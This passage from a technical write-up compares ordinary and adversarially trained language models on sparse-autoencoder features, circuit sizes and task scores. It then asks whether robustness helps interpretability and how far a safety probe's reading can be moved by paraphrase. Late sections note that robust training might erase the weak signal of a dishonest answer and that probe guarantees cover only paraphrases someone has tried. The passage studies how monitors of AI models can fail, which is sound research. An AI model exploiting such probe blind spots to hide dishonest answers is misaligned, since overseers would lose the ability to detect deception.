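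The tests used two tasks. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the year task, it has to complete a date with a year later than one given earlier, and its score is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to all other years.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
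|---|---|---|
| SAE features active in the name task | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| SAE reconstruction error | 1.160 | 1.129 |
| Accuracy in the name task | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Score in the year task | 0.671 | 0.442 |
| Connections that first reproduce 90% of the name behaviour | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Connections that first reproduce 95% of it | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model used 26% fewer features in the name task, and its SAE had slightly lower error. The model's eigenspectrum was also steeper, which could explain the lower error even if the features overlap just as much.

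The last two rows concern circuits, the sets of connections that carry out a task. Elimadi ranked the connections by estimated importance, kept the top ones and fed the others activity from a different prompt. The robust model's circuits look much smaller, but the result for 95% is less certain because the model's score did not rise steadily as connections were added. It reproduced 97% of the behaviour with 2,000 connections, 92% with 4,000 and 98% with 8,000. If a circuit has to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust model needs 8,000 connections and the ordinary model needs 16,000. At a standard of 70%, the ordinary model had the smaller circuit.

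Circuits may be more robust than single features. When *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaced the places and objects in the name task with new ones, the circuit's main components contributed about as much as before, while the effects of removing single SAE features varied more.

The robust model was worse at the year task, and across the six adversarial versions the score generally fell as robustness rose. Results on two narrow tasks are weak evidence about general ability, but they show that a model can keep one skill intact while losing part of another. Elimadi did not test whether a probe for harmful requests, or any other reading used to check safety, became more stable under paraphrase.

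### Do robustness and interpretability go together?

Many researchers hope that interpretability and robustness go together. Bereska and colleagues recount the suggestion that they are "two sides of the same coin". Adversarially trained image networks learn features that people find easier to interpret, and some methods designed to make networks more interpretable, such as penalizing input gradients, also make them more robust. There is some support from language models too. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that passing a model's activity through a sparse autoencoder makes the model harder to misuse but worsens its ordinary performance by an amount that depends on the layer.

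Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples, reducing it would make a network both more robust and easier to interpret. They add that this would unavoidably limit what the network can do, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one.

A language model could give up a lot of robustness for capacity. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses between more than 128,000 tokens using a 4,096-dimensional activity space. That is over 31 output directions per dimension, before counting features for topics, intentions or truth. Training can rearrange the overlaps between these directions but cannot remove them.

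Robust training also doesn't reliably reduce the number of features. In Bereska and colleagues' image networks, it did so mainly when the task was hard for the network's size. Predicting every kind of text is hard for almost any network, so if the same pattern holds, robust training should reduce the number of features in language models. Elimadi's results with GPT-2 are consistent with this.

A model with fewer features would be easier to survey, but not necessarily easier to check for safety. In Elimadi's toy models, adversarial training dropped the features with the weakest signals. If the only sign of a dishonest answer is a weak signal, robust training might remove it. The margin of any probe for that signal would shrink towards zero, and lower sensitivity to perturbations would not make up for the loss.

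The evidence on eigenspectra applies even less directly to safety checks, because the experiments that changed a spectrum used small image networks, and Batra and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks on their text models. Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment links adversarial training to a steeper spectrum, but it did not change the spectrum independently of adversarial training's other effects.

### Text has no small distance

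The margin argument requires a way to measure how far an input has moved. Pixels provide one because their brightness can change by 1%, but words can't change by a percentage.

Li and colleagues use edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. They assume that the change in meaning always lies between two fixed multiples of this distance. But a single edit can reverse the meaning, as when "illegal" replaces "legal", or barely change it, as when "large" replaces "big". A paraphrase may replace nearly every token without changing the meaning.

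Embeddings can be changed by small amounts, which is why Elimadi's attack used them, but most points between two words' embeddings don't correspond to any word. If two embeddings both have the average length, replacing one with the other is a change of at most 10% of that length only when their cosine similarity is at least 0.995. If they are at right angles, the change is 141% of that length. A guarantee that covers every change of up to 10% may therefore not cover any real change of wording.

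Measuring distance in the layer's activity avoids any assumption about distances between texts. If a paraphrase moves the activity by a distance D, the probe's score changes by at most wD, so the reading can't flip if wD is smaller than M. With M = 1.5 and w = 1, a paraphrase that moves the activity by less than 1.5 can't flip the reading. However, this check covers only the paraphrases that someone has tried.
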